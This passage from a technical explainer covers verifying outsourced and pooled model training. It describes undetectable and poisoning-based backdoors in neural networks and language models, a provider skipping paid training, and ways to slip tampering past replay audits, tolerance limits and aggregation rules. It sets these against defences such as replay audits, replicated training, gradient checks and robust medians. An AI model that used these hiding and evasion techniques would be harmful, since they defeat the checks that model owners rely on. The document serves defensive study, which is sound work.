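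These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because Yuan and colleagues compare the best of several attacked runs with the average of five honest ones. They argue that a real attacker could also train several models and deliver the best, but a provider would have to pay for the extra runs. The researchers tested only small image classifiers and attacked a dropout layer close to the output. Models trained without dropout are not vulnerable to this attack.

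Yuan and colleagues also argue that a provider could blame chance, since honest dropout might have dropped the same neurons. A record of which neurons were dropped at each step would quickly rule that out. If each neuron has a one-half chance of being dropped, the probability of dropping a particular one 100 times in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰. But keeping such a record costs too much, according to the paper, so the customer would rarely have one.

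As a less demanding precaution, the customer can choose the seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices. This fixes the order and the dropped values in advance, so a replay audit can later check them. For each class, the customer can also check how many of its pictures the model recognises and how many of the model's answers naming that class are correct. Checking both figures would expose all three dropout attacks, while checking only the first would miss the last attack.

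### What "undetectable" means

These attacks leave some evidence for a customer who knows where to look. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a provider could leave no evidence in the finished model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the last digits of any requested amount so that the model approves the loan. The company then sells this service to applicants.

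The formal definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a model h, while the dishonest one produces a backdoored model h̃ and a key that lets its holder change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Suppose a detector flags a share p of honest models and a share p̃ of backdoored ones. The backdoor is undetectable if |p̃ − p| is close to zero for every efficient detector. "Efficient" means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

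Whether a backdoor can be detected depends heavily on the detector's access to the classifier. If the detector can only send inputs and read the answers, a provider can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The provider uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It adds a signature check alongside the classifier, and a valid signature in the input overrides the classifier's answer. Testing would almost never find a valid signature by accident. There are about 10⁷⁷ strings of 256 bits, and trying a billion a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them.

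This result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who has seen some valid triggers still can't produce new ones. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check from anyone who reads the weights, and a customer who specified the architecture might notice the extra part. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to image classifiers and identifies the computation needed to check signatures as its main disadvantage.

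Hiding a backdoor from someone who can inspect the weights is much harder, and the 2022 paper proves it possible only for two simple types of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, so training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers. These numbers look like ordinary noise but contain a faint pattern along a secret direction, and moving an input in that direction changes the network's answer. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

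*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the approach to some deep networks. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets the provider find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The table compares the four results.

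| Backdoor | Networks covered | What the inspector can use | Mathematical assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Weights and training data | Certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Weights and training data | A hidden cluster in a random network is hard to find |
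| Deep network with a random first layer | Deep networks that meet the conditions above | Weights, with unlimited computing time | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from exploiting it |

A compute provider can hide a backdoor successfully and still gain no special power from it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the key can outperform the holder of the cosine backdoor at finding inputs that change the model's answer. Their own construction avoids this problem.

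None of the proofs for weight inspection covers a large language model trained in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proofs rely on the weights coming from a known random distribution, which gives the inspector a clear idea of what a clean model looks like. Ordinary training changes the weights in ways that nobody can describe so exactly. Other researchers have used a technique for scrambling programs to extend the result to arbitrary networks, but the technique remains impractical. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that their backdoors in modern image classifiers are undetectable but haven't proved it.

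### What a clean inspection is worth

The theorem shows that some backdoors can pass every feasible inspection, but it doesn't establish how many providers have planted one. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 1% chance that a provider planted a perfectly hidden backdoor. The inspection gives the same result either way, so the chance is still 1% afterwards. For an ordinary backdoor that the inspection would find 80% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance from 1% to about 0.2%. Inspection is worth doing, but it can't replace evidence about how the training ran.

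Checking the calculations isn't enough either if the provider chose the random numbers. In all three constructions that withstand weight inspection, the provider runs the agreed algorithm correctly and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that it ran the algorithm would pass. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it generated them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

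A data contributor can't plant a cryptographically hidden backdoor just by labelling poisoned examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) explains that if a training program can learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same program and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model never acquires the backdoor. To hide a backdoor cryptographically, an attacker needs another way to alter the model, such as through its weights or the training randomness, both of which a compute provider controls.

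Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction both worked when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both failed when it was hard. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an unsuspecting owner won't have. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves. It therefore shows an advantage that providers have over data contributors, but it doesn't make poisoned data easy to detect.

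### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Extra training can fail to remove a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a provider can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but every gradient is zero, which means further training changes nothing. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that it learned nothing, so the method is more useful as a proof than as a way to hide tampering. It is unclear whether the backdoors that withstand weight inspection would also survive further training.

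Another option is to add random noise to each input, run the model several times and average the answers. This can neutralise triggers that make only small changes to the input. A provider who expects this defence can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way to remove some backdoors with mathematical certainty about the result's security, up to a small chance of failure. The idea is to avoid asking the model about the suspicious input directly. Suppose fares are 3 euros a kilometre, but a backdoor makes the taxi model quote zero for a ride of exactly 5 km. The owner can ask for the price of a 7 km ride and a 2 km ride, and subtract one from the other:

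21 − 6 = 15 euros

The owner picks the two distances at random each time, so the attacker can't know which ones to corrupt. A few corrupted answers don't matter if the owner repeats the calculation with different pairs and combines the results. The owner doesn't need access to the weights or need to know whether a backdoor exists.

The method requires the true answers to follow a suitable pattern. The paper covers data whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. A fare fits, but the correct reply to a customer's complaint doesn't, because no one knows how to calculate it from replies to two random messages. Using the method for chatbots is so far only a direction for research.

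### Charging for work that was never done

A compute provider that skips part of the training saves money immediately, whereas planting a backdoor takes skill and helps the attacker only if they can later get a trigger to the model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting What You Cannot See* why the customer of a fine-tuning service might not notice skipped training. With a proprietary model, the customer supplies data and settings, then sends requests to the finished model, but never receives its weights. The customer therefore has no evidence that the answers come from the training it paid for.

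Suppose a customer pays for three passes over 100,000 examples, and the provider makes one pass over 50,000. The provider processes 50,000 examples instead of 300,000, or one-sixth of the work. At about 3.6 cents per example, the cost in the earlier fine-tuning run, the full job would cost $10,800 in computing. The provider would spend $1,800 and keep the other $9,000.

The shortened run could still teach the model much of the customer's style. Without an honestly trained model for comparison, the customer can't easily tell whether a disappointing result comes from too little training or poor data. An accidental error could also look like deliberate shortening, for example if the provider's software stopped reading the dataset halfway through. To get a refund, though, the customer only needs to show that some of the training wasn't done, whatever the reason.

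A provider could also fine-tune the agreed model and then answer requests with a cheaper one. This can be more profitable than skimping on the training, because it saves money on every request. Checking the training alone would miss this, so Jin and colleagues propose verifying both the training and the answers.

Some customers could mark their data by adding a few examples with unusual answers, then test whether the finished model has learned them. Jin and colleagues say an existing method of this kind catches only providers who skip fine-tuning entirely. In the example above, the 50,000 examples used would still include about half of the marked ones, so the model might well pass the test.

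An ordinary commercial provider seems more likely to commit fraud than sabotage. Fraud earns money from every customer, needs no accomplice and carries less legal risk than attacking a bank's loan system. This judgement is based on incentives, not measured rates.

### How plausible a hostile provider is

A large cloud company has good reasons to behave honestly. SpaceXAI, for instance, can earn up to $15 billion a year from renting data centres to Anthropic, and it could lose that income and be sued if it tampered with Anthropic's models. As a competitor, it might also gain from tampering, but it would be an obvious suspect.

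Not everyone with access to the machines shares the provider's interests. Yuan and colleagues list rogue employees and hackers as possible attackers, along with the provider itself. When an employee takes a bribe, it is the provider that risks losing contracts. An attacker also doesn't need to control the whole training program. According to Shumailov and colleagues, malicious code in the operating system, a disk, the storage software or the program that loads the batches could change the order of the data. In large systems, different parties may control each of these.

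The LiteLLM attack on Mercor showed that intruders can reach AI companies through shared software, although reports on that case describe theft rather than altered training. Someone could also replace a model after training, while the customer downloads it. When Gu and colleagues examined a popular collection of pretrained models in 2017, they found one whose file no longer matched its published hash, which none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned. The researchers suspected an innocent update. Another 22 entries had no hash to check.

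Resellers add another party whose honesty the customer has to judge. A contract with a well-known cloud company gives some protection even if a smaller firm owns the machines, because the customer can claim damages from the company it paid. But the customer is relying on the well-known company's reputation, while the smaller firm's staff have access to the hardware. A small reseller that competes only on price also has less to lose if a customer leaves.

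Evidence of actual sabotage is thin. Gu, Shumailov, Yuan and their colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves, so their results show only what a provider could do. Yuan and colleagues mention a startup that sued Tencent Cloud in 2019 for allegedly degrading its model's performance. Press reports in 2024 described an insider at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who allegedly sabotaged model training, but that case would support concern about insiders more than about outside providers. The small number of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful backdoor or a shortened run might never be discovered.

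Reputation protects customers only to the extent that they can catch a dishonest provider. Suppose cheating on the job above gains the provider $9,000, and getting caught would cost it $200,000 in future profit from that customer and others. Cheating then pays on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 4.5%. If the future loss were $2 million, the threshold would drop to 0.45%, but neither loss would deter a provider whose customer never checks.

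## Checking that the provider ran the agreed training

A customer checking a provider's work usually looks first at the loss curve, which the provider reports and can fake convincingly in minutes. In one test by Xia and colleagues, the training record listed a loss of 1.567 for a step whose real loss was 1.317. Either number would look normal on a chart because losses vary from step to step. The researchers found the false value by repeating the step.

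Most of the checks in this section involve redoing the provider's calculation. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can do this, because together they determine the new weights. If the taxi-fare model starts at 2 and the agreed training step gives 2.5, a recorded value of 1.3 shows that the provider did something else. With a real model, though, two machines can run the same step correctly from identical numbers and return slightly different weights, so a customer has to be able to tell such differences from cheating.

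### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round most numbers when storing them, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it gets −65,503, which the format can't store. It rounds this to −65,504, and then adding 65,504 gives 0.

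Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). Each number in the result is a sum of many products, and different chips group the additions differently. Badash and colleagues report a sum of four products that comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100. Such a difference slightly changes the model's weights. The next step starts from the changed weights, so the gap can grow over a run.

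Some of the disagreement comes from software, and a developer can remove it by fixing the order of operations. The rest comes from the chips, whose makers don't publish every detail of how the chips add numbers. Badash and colleagues worked out these details by giving the chips carefully chosen numbers. For example, they added a tiny product to two large ones that cancel, and checked whether the tiny one affected the result. They found that the A100 adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight. The newer H100 adds all sixteen products at once and keeps one more binary digit. Both chips cut off surplus digits instead of rounding them.

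The researchers used these rules to write a program that reproduces the chips' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. It matched the chips to the last digit in all 100,000 random tests with 16-by-16 matrices. The paper reports that the L40S's generation adds numbers the same way as the A100's, but it doesn't explain why the two chips disagreed on the sum of four products.

With such a program, an auditor could check a provider's arithmetic without owning the same chips, and the provider could train at full speed. So far it covers single multiplications on three generations of Nvidia chips. Nobody has yet used it to reproduce a whole model, which also involves operations such as the attention step that relates the words of a text to one another.

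The program is also slow, taking between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on a personal computer's processor. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token. One step of the company's run from the earlier example, with 7 billion weights and 32 replies of 400 tokens, would involve as much arithmetic as about 3,900 of these multiplications and take about two days. At its present speed, the program is better suited to checking a single disputed multiplication than to repeating a training run.

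### A replay audit, stage by stage

In a replay audit, the auditor repeats selected training steps from saved checkpoints and checks whether they produce the recorded results. Xia and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by having the auditor use the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, with settings that fix the order of operations. Honest results then have to match the auditor's exactly. The researchers repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched exactly.

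Their audit has five stages:

1. The customer and the provider agree on a specification that covers the starting model, the training settings and the dataset. They publish hashes of all three, so that neither side can change them later.
2. During training, the provider writes a record of every step. It contains hashes of the full training state before and after the step, identifies the batch, and gives the loss, the learning rate and the overall size of the weight change. The provider hashes each record along with a link to the previous one, and saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
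3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by sending the auditor hashes that cover all the records and the final weights.
4. The auditor draws random steps to check. In the full design, the random numbers come from a public service that releases new ones at fixed times, so neither side can choose them.
5. For each drawn step, the provider hands over the last checkpoint before it and the batches used since then. The auditor repeats the training from that checkpoint and compares every result with the sealed records.

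The training steps to be checked have to be drawn after the provider's records are sealed. A provider that knew the steps in advance could carry out those steps honestly and skip the others. If the records weren't sealed, it could fix them after seeing which steps were drawn.

The researchers also removed parts of the record to see what each one prevents. Without the hash of the specification, a provider could swap in a cheaper starting model unnoticed. Without the batch, it could train on other data, and without the checkpoint hashes, it could forge a checkpoint near the end of the run. An older version of the checker didn't rerun all the training since the last checkpoint, and it accepted two forged records that the current version rejects.

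The prototype is simpler than the design. It draws random numbers on the auditor's computer, and it checks the batches' hashes without proving that the batches belong to the agreed dataset. A customer worried about swapped data should therefore compare the batches with its own copy of the dataset.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a run has N steps, of which k are bad, and the auditor checks s of them at random. The chance of drawing at least one bad step is

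P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 steps, 5 bad ones and 10 checks, the auditor misses only if all five bad steps are among the 190 that nobody checks:

1 − (190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) × (187/197) × (186/196) ≈ 22.8%

Xia and colleagues give these figures for a run of 200 steps:

| Bad steps | Chance that 10 checks hit one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
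|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

Random checks are much better at catching fraud than sabotage, because a provider has to skip many steps to save a lot of money. If a provider ran only 700 of 1,000 steps, ten checks would catch it about 97% of the time. If it did one-sixth of the work and invented the records for the rest, three checks would catch it more than 99% of the time.

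A malicious provider may need to corrupt only one training step. For example, it could write backdoored weights into memory at step 500 and follow the rules from then on. Every later step would pass a check, because the provider calculated it correctly from the altered weights. In a run of 1,000 steps, checking ten at random would give a 1% chance of finding the bad step, and a 90% chance would require checking 900.

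The formula somewhat understates how much the audit covers, because each check also covers the steps since the last checkpoint. In one set of 200-step runs with five skipped updates and a checkpoint every five steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random checks would cover at least one skipped update 55% of the time. Wider gaps between checkpoints increase coverage but require repeating more steps. Ten checks require about 28 repeated steps with a checkpoint every five steps, and about 86 with one every 20.

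### What a replay audit costs

Xia and colleagues tried the whole procedure on a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for 100 steps with low-rank adaptation. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false weight-change figure at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps, passed the first seven and rejected step 35, where the recorded weight change was zero but repeating the step gave 0.085. The auditor also rejected steps 19 and 51 in separate tests aimed at them. These results show that the parts work together, but a single random draw is weak evidence of how often such an audit succeeds. Ten purely random checks would include at least one of the three bad steps only about 27% of the time.

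The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself. It stopped at the eighth of its ten targets, but by then it had repeated 34 steps, some of them more than once. An audit of all 100 steps of a smaller model's run repeated 395 steps, because the checker handled each target separately. A customer who wants to check every step would waste less computation by rerunning the training from the start.

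The provider also has to make training exactly repeatable, whether or not an audit follows. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this made training 13.4% slower with texts of up to 512 tokens and 49.9% slower with texts of up to 2,048. Nearly all of the extra time came from keeping operations in a fixed order. Writing and hashing the records added less than 1%.

To reduce the number of checks, the researchers directed 80% of them at the 15% of steps with the most unusual losses and weight changes. This worked well when the provider had used four times the agreed learning rate. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, when five steps were bad, 12 guided checks gave the same 90% chance of finding a bad step as 37 random ones. The audit took 49% less time with five bad steps and 67% less with ten. But when the provider had skipped five updates, none of those steps looked unusual, so the audit needed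 46 checks instead of 37 and took 38% longer.

These comparisons make guided checks look better than they would in a real audit, because the researchers knew which steps were bad when they set the number of checks. A real auditor wouldn't know, and the provider supplies the figures used to choose which steps to check. When the researchers replaced the figures at the bad steps with smoothed ones, guided checking always did worse than random checking. Random checks are therefore the safer default against a provider that knows how the audit works.

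### Giving the same work to several providers

Replay audits require an auditor with suitable machines. In replicated training, the customer instead gives the same stretch of training to several providers and compares what they return. Jia and colleagues designed a version for customers with almost no computing power of their own. One provider trains the whole model in stretches of, say, 2,000 steps and returns the weights after each. For randomly chosen stretches, the customer also sends the starting weights and instructions to the other providers.

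The providers in the experiments used different random seeds, so even honestly trained models differed. The customer therefore measures how differently each pair of models behaves by comparing their outputs on a set of partly masked images. Honestly trained models should behave similarly because they learned the same task from the same starting point. A backdoored model has learned something extra, so it should behave differently from honestly trained models and from models with other backdoors.

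Models from 16 providers form 120 pairs. If the customer assumes that at least eight providers are honest, it looks for the 28 distances that lie closest together, since eight honest models form 28 pairs. A statistical test then checks whether the main provider's model is that close to enough of the others. In an experiment where eight of the 16 providers each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers.

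This is a good result, because these backdoors are hard to find by other means. Neural Cleanse, the trigger search mentioned earlier, missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker trained on the poisoned images at one-hundredth of the normal learning rate. Jia and colleagues also deliberately made some backdoors weak so that a drop in the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal them. But the main experiments used image classifiers that are far smaller than a modern language model.

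The method also depends on the providers not working together. If two of three providers planted the same backdoor, their models could resemble each other more than either resembled the third, and the customer might reject the honest provider. Attackers wouldn't need to coordinate if they used the same published attack with the same settings. A customer may also believe it has hired three independent providers when two of them rent machines from the same owner.

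If the customer has n providers run the same m stretches of k steps, this adds m × k × (n − 1) training steps. The chance that these stretches include the one in which a provider cheated is m × k / T, where T is the number of steps in the full run. For a run of 45 stretches and three providers, repeating five stretches adds 22% to the number of training steps and has an 11% chance of including a single bad stretch, while repeating all 45 triples the number of steps.

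### Allowing for small differences

A verifier can also handle rounding differences by repeating a stretch of training on any suitable machine and accepting the provider's result if the two are close enough. *Proof-of-Learning*, the 2021 paper that supplied the update rule at the start, takes this approach. The provider saves checkpoints and records which examples it used. The verifier repeats the stretches with the largest weight changes and measures how far its weights are from the provider's.

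Xia and colleagues cite *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 security conference paper, to warn that a provider could make many small changes, each within the permitted distance, that add up. A tighter limit would leave less room to cheat but might reject honest providers whose chips round differently. Xia and colleagues therefore require an exact match.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also tolerates small differences, but compares gradients instead of weights. Its checker repeats the training from one saved checkpoint to the next, then computes the gradient on one batch at both the weights it reached and the weights the provider reported. Comparing weights can hide tampering because the update rule scales the gradient down before applying it to the weights. A single overall distance can also hide a large change to a few weights among the many small differences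 that arise in honest training, so the checker looks at the whole distribution of differences.

To set the limits, the researchers trained honestly on ten types of graphics chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They recorded the largest differences and tripled them to add a margin. Before this increase, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests. With the margin, the highest rate was 1.1%, which occurred when the researchers reused limits from one dataset on another.

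The next test used a provider that knew the limits. At each training step, the provider added a scaled-down second gradient that pushed the model towards a wrong answer the provider had chosen. The targets were 100 cases that were easy to attack because the correct answer was only just ahead of the wrong one. With no check, the attack changed 86% of these answers in a language model with 4 billion parameters. The strongest version that would pass a re-created form of replicated training still changed 64%, even though six of the seven providers were honest. The strongest version that stayed within OVIG's limits changed none.

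Comparing weight distances after every step also blocked the attack on the language model. With 2,000 steps between checkpoints, this method let all 100 changes through, while OVIG still let none through. The researchers built their own versions of the rival methods, so the original designs might do better. The comparison also tested small nudges to particular answers, which are harder to notice than the backdoors that Jia and colleagues studied.

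An ordinary test score would not have exposed the nudges. In a separate experiment, the provider changed ten chosen answers in an image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Su and colleagues estimate that their scheme adds 14.3% to the computation for a million-step run when five checkers examine 5% of the stretches. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to set the limits and assumes that most of the checkers are honest. The run trained only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. At 2,000 steps per stretch, the checkers would open 25 of 500 stretches, so a provider that cheated in only one would escape detection 95% of the time.

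To make up for this, the provider pays a deposit that it loses if it is caught cheating. The researchers calculate that $493 would be enough in their example if the checkers examined 5% of the stretches, or $2,436 if they examined only 1%. The deposit must grow with the provider's potential gain, so deposits work better against small frauds than against valuable sabotage. If a working backdoor were worth $1 million to the provider, the required deposit would be about $21 million at the 5% rate.

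### Referees and mathematical proofs

If providers can reproduce each other's results exactly, the customer needs only one of them to be honest. Refereed delegation relies on this, and *Verde* (2025) applies it to machine learning. Two or more providers run the same training and report hashes of their checkpoints. If the hashes match, the customer accepts the model. If not, a referee looks for the point where the runs first differ. It checks the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Ten comparisons can find one step among 1,000. The referee then narrows the search to a single operation, carries it out and sees which provider was right.

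The referee therefore needs very little computing power, so it could use an exact but slow program such as Hawkeye. The providers do much more work, because at least two of them must complete the whole run. *Verde* also requires operations that give identical digits on different hardware, and Badash and colleagues note that fixing the arithmetic this way often slows it down considerably. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which shares several authors with *Verde*, presents an entire training run as fully auditable. Xia and colleagues class both as systems that rely on exactly repeatable arithmetic.

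Mathematical proofs could make both the second provider and the repetition unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider produces a file showing that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers it used. Anyone can check the file quickly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (2026) present such proofs for low-rank adaptation. The customer has to trust that the cryptography is sound and that the proof covers every part of the training step. If the proof left out the learning-rate schedule, for example, the provider could change the schedule and still produce a valid proof.

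The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. Xia and colleagues quote *VeriLoRA*'s own figure of 122 to 249 seconds per training step. An ordinary step took about 3.5 seconds in their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, though the two figures may be for models of different sizes. Jin and colleagues cite a proof system that took up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and they consider such proofs impractical for large models.

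Jin and colleagues address a case that most of the other methods don't cover, where the customer never receives the weights. In their design, the provider commits to hashes during training, and a protected area of its processor later repeats small blocks of the work. The customer learns only whether those blocks passed the check. The design requires trust in the maker of the protected hardware.

The table compares the main methods. The last column gives the largest model for which these papers report a result.

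| Method | What the customer has to trust | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay audit (Xia and colleagues) | The auditor, and that the provider can't predict the draw | Training 13.4–49.9% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit | 7 billion parameters for a full audit, 14 billion for exact repetition |
| Replicated training (Jia and colleagues) | That enough providers are honest and the others don't cooperate | One extra run of each repeated stretch for every added provider | VGG-19, an image classifier; 4 billion in a re-created version |
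| *Proof-of-Learning* | That the permitted distance is too small to exploit | Saved checkpoints and repeated stretches | 4 billion in a re-created version |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Most of the checkers, honestly set limits and the deterrent effect of deposits | 14.3% more computing with 5% of stretches checked | 4 billion, with only some of the weights trained |
| Refereed delegation (*Verde*) and exact repetition (*OPEN-1B*) | The referee and at least one provider | At least two full runs with slower arithmetic if there is a referee | About 1 billion, judging by *OPEN-1B*'s name |
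| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography, and that the proof covers the whole step | 122–249 seconds per step for low-rank adaptation | 13 billion, for producing one token and not for training |

None of these results comes close to the size of a frontier training run, which also spreads each step over thousands of chips.

### Poisoned data passes every check

These methods all test whether the provider followed the instructions, which include the dataset, so they don't detect data that was already altered. In the taxi-fare example, honest training on the altered price moved the weight to 1.3. An auditor who repeats that step also gets 1.3 and approves it. Other providers would return the same weight, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that it was computed correctly.

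In a simulation of their audit, Xia and colleagues included poisoned data that both sides had agreed to use, and the detection rate for it was 0%. This follows from their definition of a violation, which excludes agreed data even if it is poisoned. That definition is right for an audit that checks whether the provider ran the agreed training. The audit would also miss a backdoor in the pretrained model, because it confirms that training started from the agreed weights, and the backdoor is part of those weights.

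Such an audit still makes it easier to find poisoned data later. Once a customer has confirmed that the provider used the agreed batches at every step, it knows the model was trained on the data in its own copy of the dataset, so it can usefully search that copy for poisoned examples even if it doesn't trust the provider. If the customer checked only a sample of steps, the provider could have added other examples in the rest.

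### Choosing a check for the 7-billion-parameter example

The company in the earlier example spends $192,000 on replies and $1,152 to train on them for 1,000 steps. At these prices, it has little reason to check only a sample of the steps. It can have a second provider repeat the whole run and compare the results, which would reveal even a single bad step.

If exact arithmetic makes each run 13.4% more expensive, two runs cost about $2,613. The extra $1,461 over one unchecked run is less than 1% of the price of the data. The 13.4% figure applies to texts of up to 512 tokens, and the company's replies average 400 tokens. Ten random checks would be cheaper and would catch a provider that skipped a large part of the work, but they would miss a single bad step 99% of the time.

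Exact repetition may not work with the company's planned set-up. The company intended to update all the weights on a server with eight chips. The chips have to add their gradients together, and the order of those additions can also affect the result. Xia and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation, at about 3.5 seconds per step with batches of 32 examples. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take roughly an hour on one chip. If low-rank adaptation gives good enough replies, the company should prefer it, because the conditions are closer to those in the tests and a second run would cost only a few dollars.

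It would also make checkpoints much easier to store. A checkpoint in the 7-billion-parameter test took up about 61 megabytes. If all the weights were trained, a checkpoint holding them and AdamW's two running averages would take up about 84 gigabytes. Saving one every five steps would add up to 12 gigabytes for the smaller checkpoints and 17 terabytes for the larger ones.

Before training, the company should choose the random seed itself and fix the software versions, the chip type and the order of the examples. It should then run the first 20 steps with both providers and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, the set-up is probably the cause, and the company can correct it before paying for two full runs. It should also ask who owns the machines, since two providers that rent from the same data centre don't give independent results. Using two providers also exposes the customer data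 to both.

This plan would not work with a managed service that never releases the weights. The company would have to rely on a design such as the one by Jin and colleagues, if the service offered it, or trust the provider. A full repeat may be too expensive for a developer whose run costs tens of millions of dollars, so random checks would be more realistic. They would protect well against skipped work but poorly against a single well-hidden change.

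If the company's two runs end with different weights, it should find the first checkpoint where the hashes differ and have a third provider rerun the five steps before it. This costs very little and shows which of the two results can be reproduced. If the third result matches neither, that points to a fault in the set-up, and the company should not use either model until it finds the cause.

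## Judging training pooled across many owners' machines

The company in the example can have a second provider repeat its run because it holds the data and chooses the random seed. Repeating a run is often impossible in pooled training, where many owners' machines train one model. Each owner controls a machine and often the data on it, so any one of them can poison examples, alter the calculation or skip it, and the model owner sees only the update that machine sends.

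The older form is federated learning, which suits participants who can't share their data. Ten hospitals, for example, could each train a copy of a model on their own patients' records and send the change in its weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the ten changes, applies the average to the model and sends the new model back for another round. In the newer form, open pooled training, strangers contribute machines to train a language model, usually on public text and often for payment. These contributors may be anonymous, whereas hospitals know each other and can sign contracts.

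### What one participant can do to an average

Suppose ten participants each send one number, and the coordinator applies the average. Nine send +1. The tenth wants an average of −1, so it sends −19:

(9 × 1 − 19) / 10 = −1

Giving participants unequal weights doesn't solve the problem. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no rule based on a weighted sum tolerates even one Byzantine participant, meaning one that may send anything. If the coordinator multiplies the attacker's number by w and the other weighted contributions add up to S, the attacker can get any result R by sending (R − S) / w. In the example, the attacker would send (−1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −19.

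The coordinator can instead limit the size of each update (clipping) or take the median of the updates. The table compares these rules in three situations.

| Rule | Nine send +1, one sends −19 | Six send +1, four send −19 | Nine send 0, one sends −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | −7 | −0.1 |
| Average after limiting every update to size 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Clipping reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. The attackers don't affect the median until they make up half of the participants. When five of the ten send −19, the median falls to −9.

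A real update contains millions or billions of numbers, so the coordinator needs a rule that can judge whole lists of numbers. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each update by how close it is to its nearest neighbours and applies only the one with the best score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates to speed up training (*PIRATE*, 2019). Krum compares every pair of updates, so the number of comparisons grows from 45 with ten participants to almost 500,000 with a thousand.

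*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses a different rule against attackers who know everything about the system. The coordinator averages the updates in small groups, then takes the geometric median of the group averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Grouping evens out chance differences between honest participants, but it lets one attacker corrupt a whole group's average. If ten participants form five pairs, three attackers in different pairs corrupt three of the five averages and can control the result. A median of the ten individual updates would have withstood four attackers.

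### Patient attackers and unusual hospitals

All these rules work against extreme updates, so an attacker can send ones that look normal. Suppose the nine honest numbers are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.4, and the attacker sends 0.6 in every round. The median drops from 1.0 to 0.95. No rule based on a single round can distinguish the attacker from the honest participant who also sent 0.6. A coordinator that kept records would notice that one participant was always at the low end, but an honest hospital whose patients are older than average might be too.

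Backdoors make this problem worse because honest updates to the weights that respond to a trigger are close to zero. With clipping, the attacker moves the weight in the last column of the table by −0.1 each round, or −1 after ten rounds, and no other participant reverses the change. Using the median blocks the change. But if the participant sending −1 is the only hospital that treats a certain rare disease, the median also stops the model from learning about that disease. The poison-resistant settings in *Mithridates* similarly made models worse at learning rare categories.

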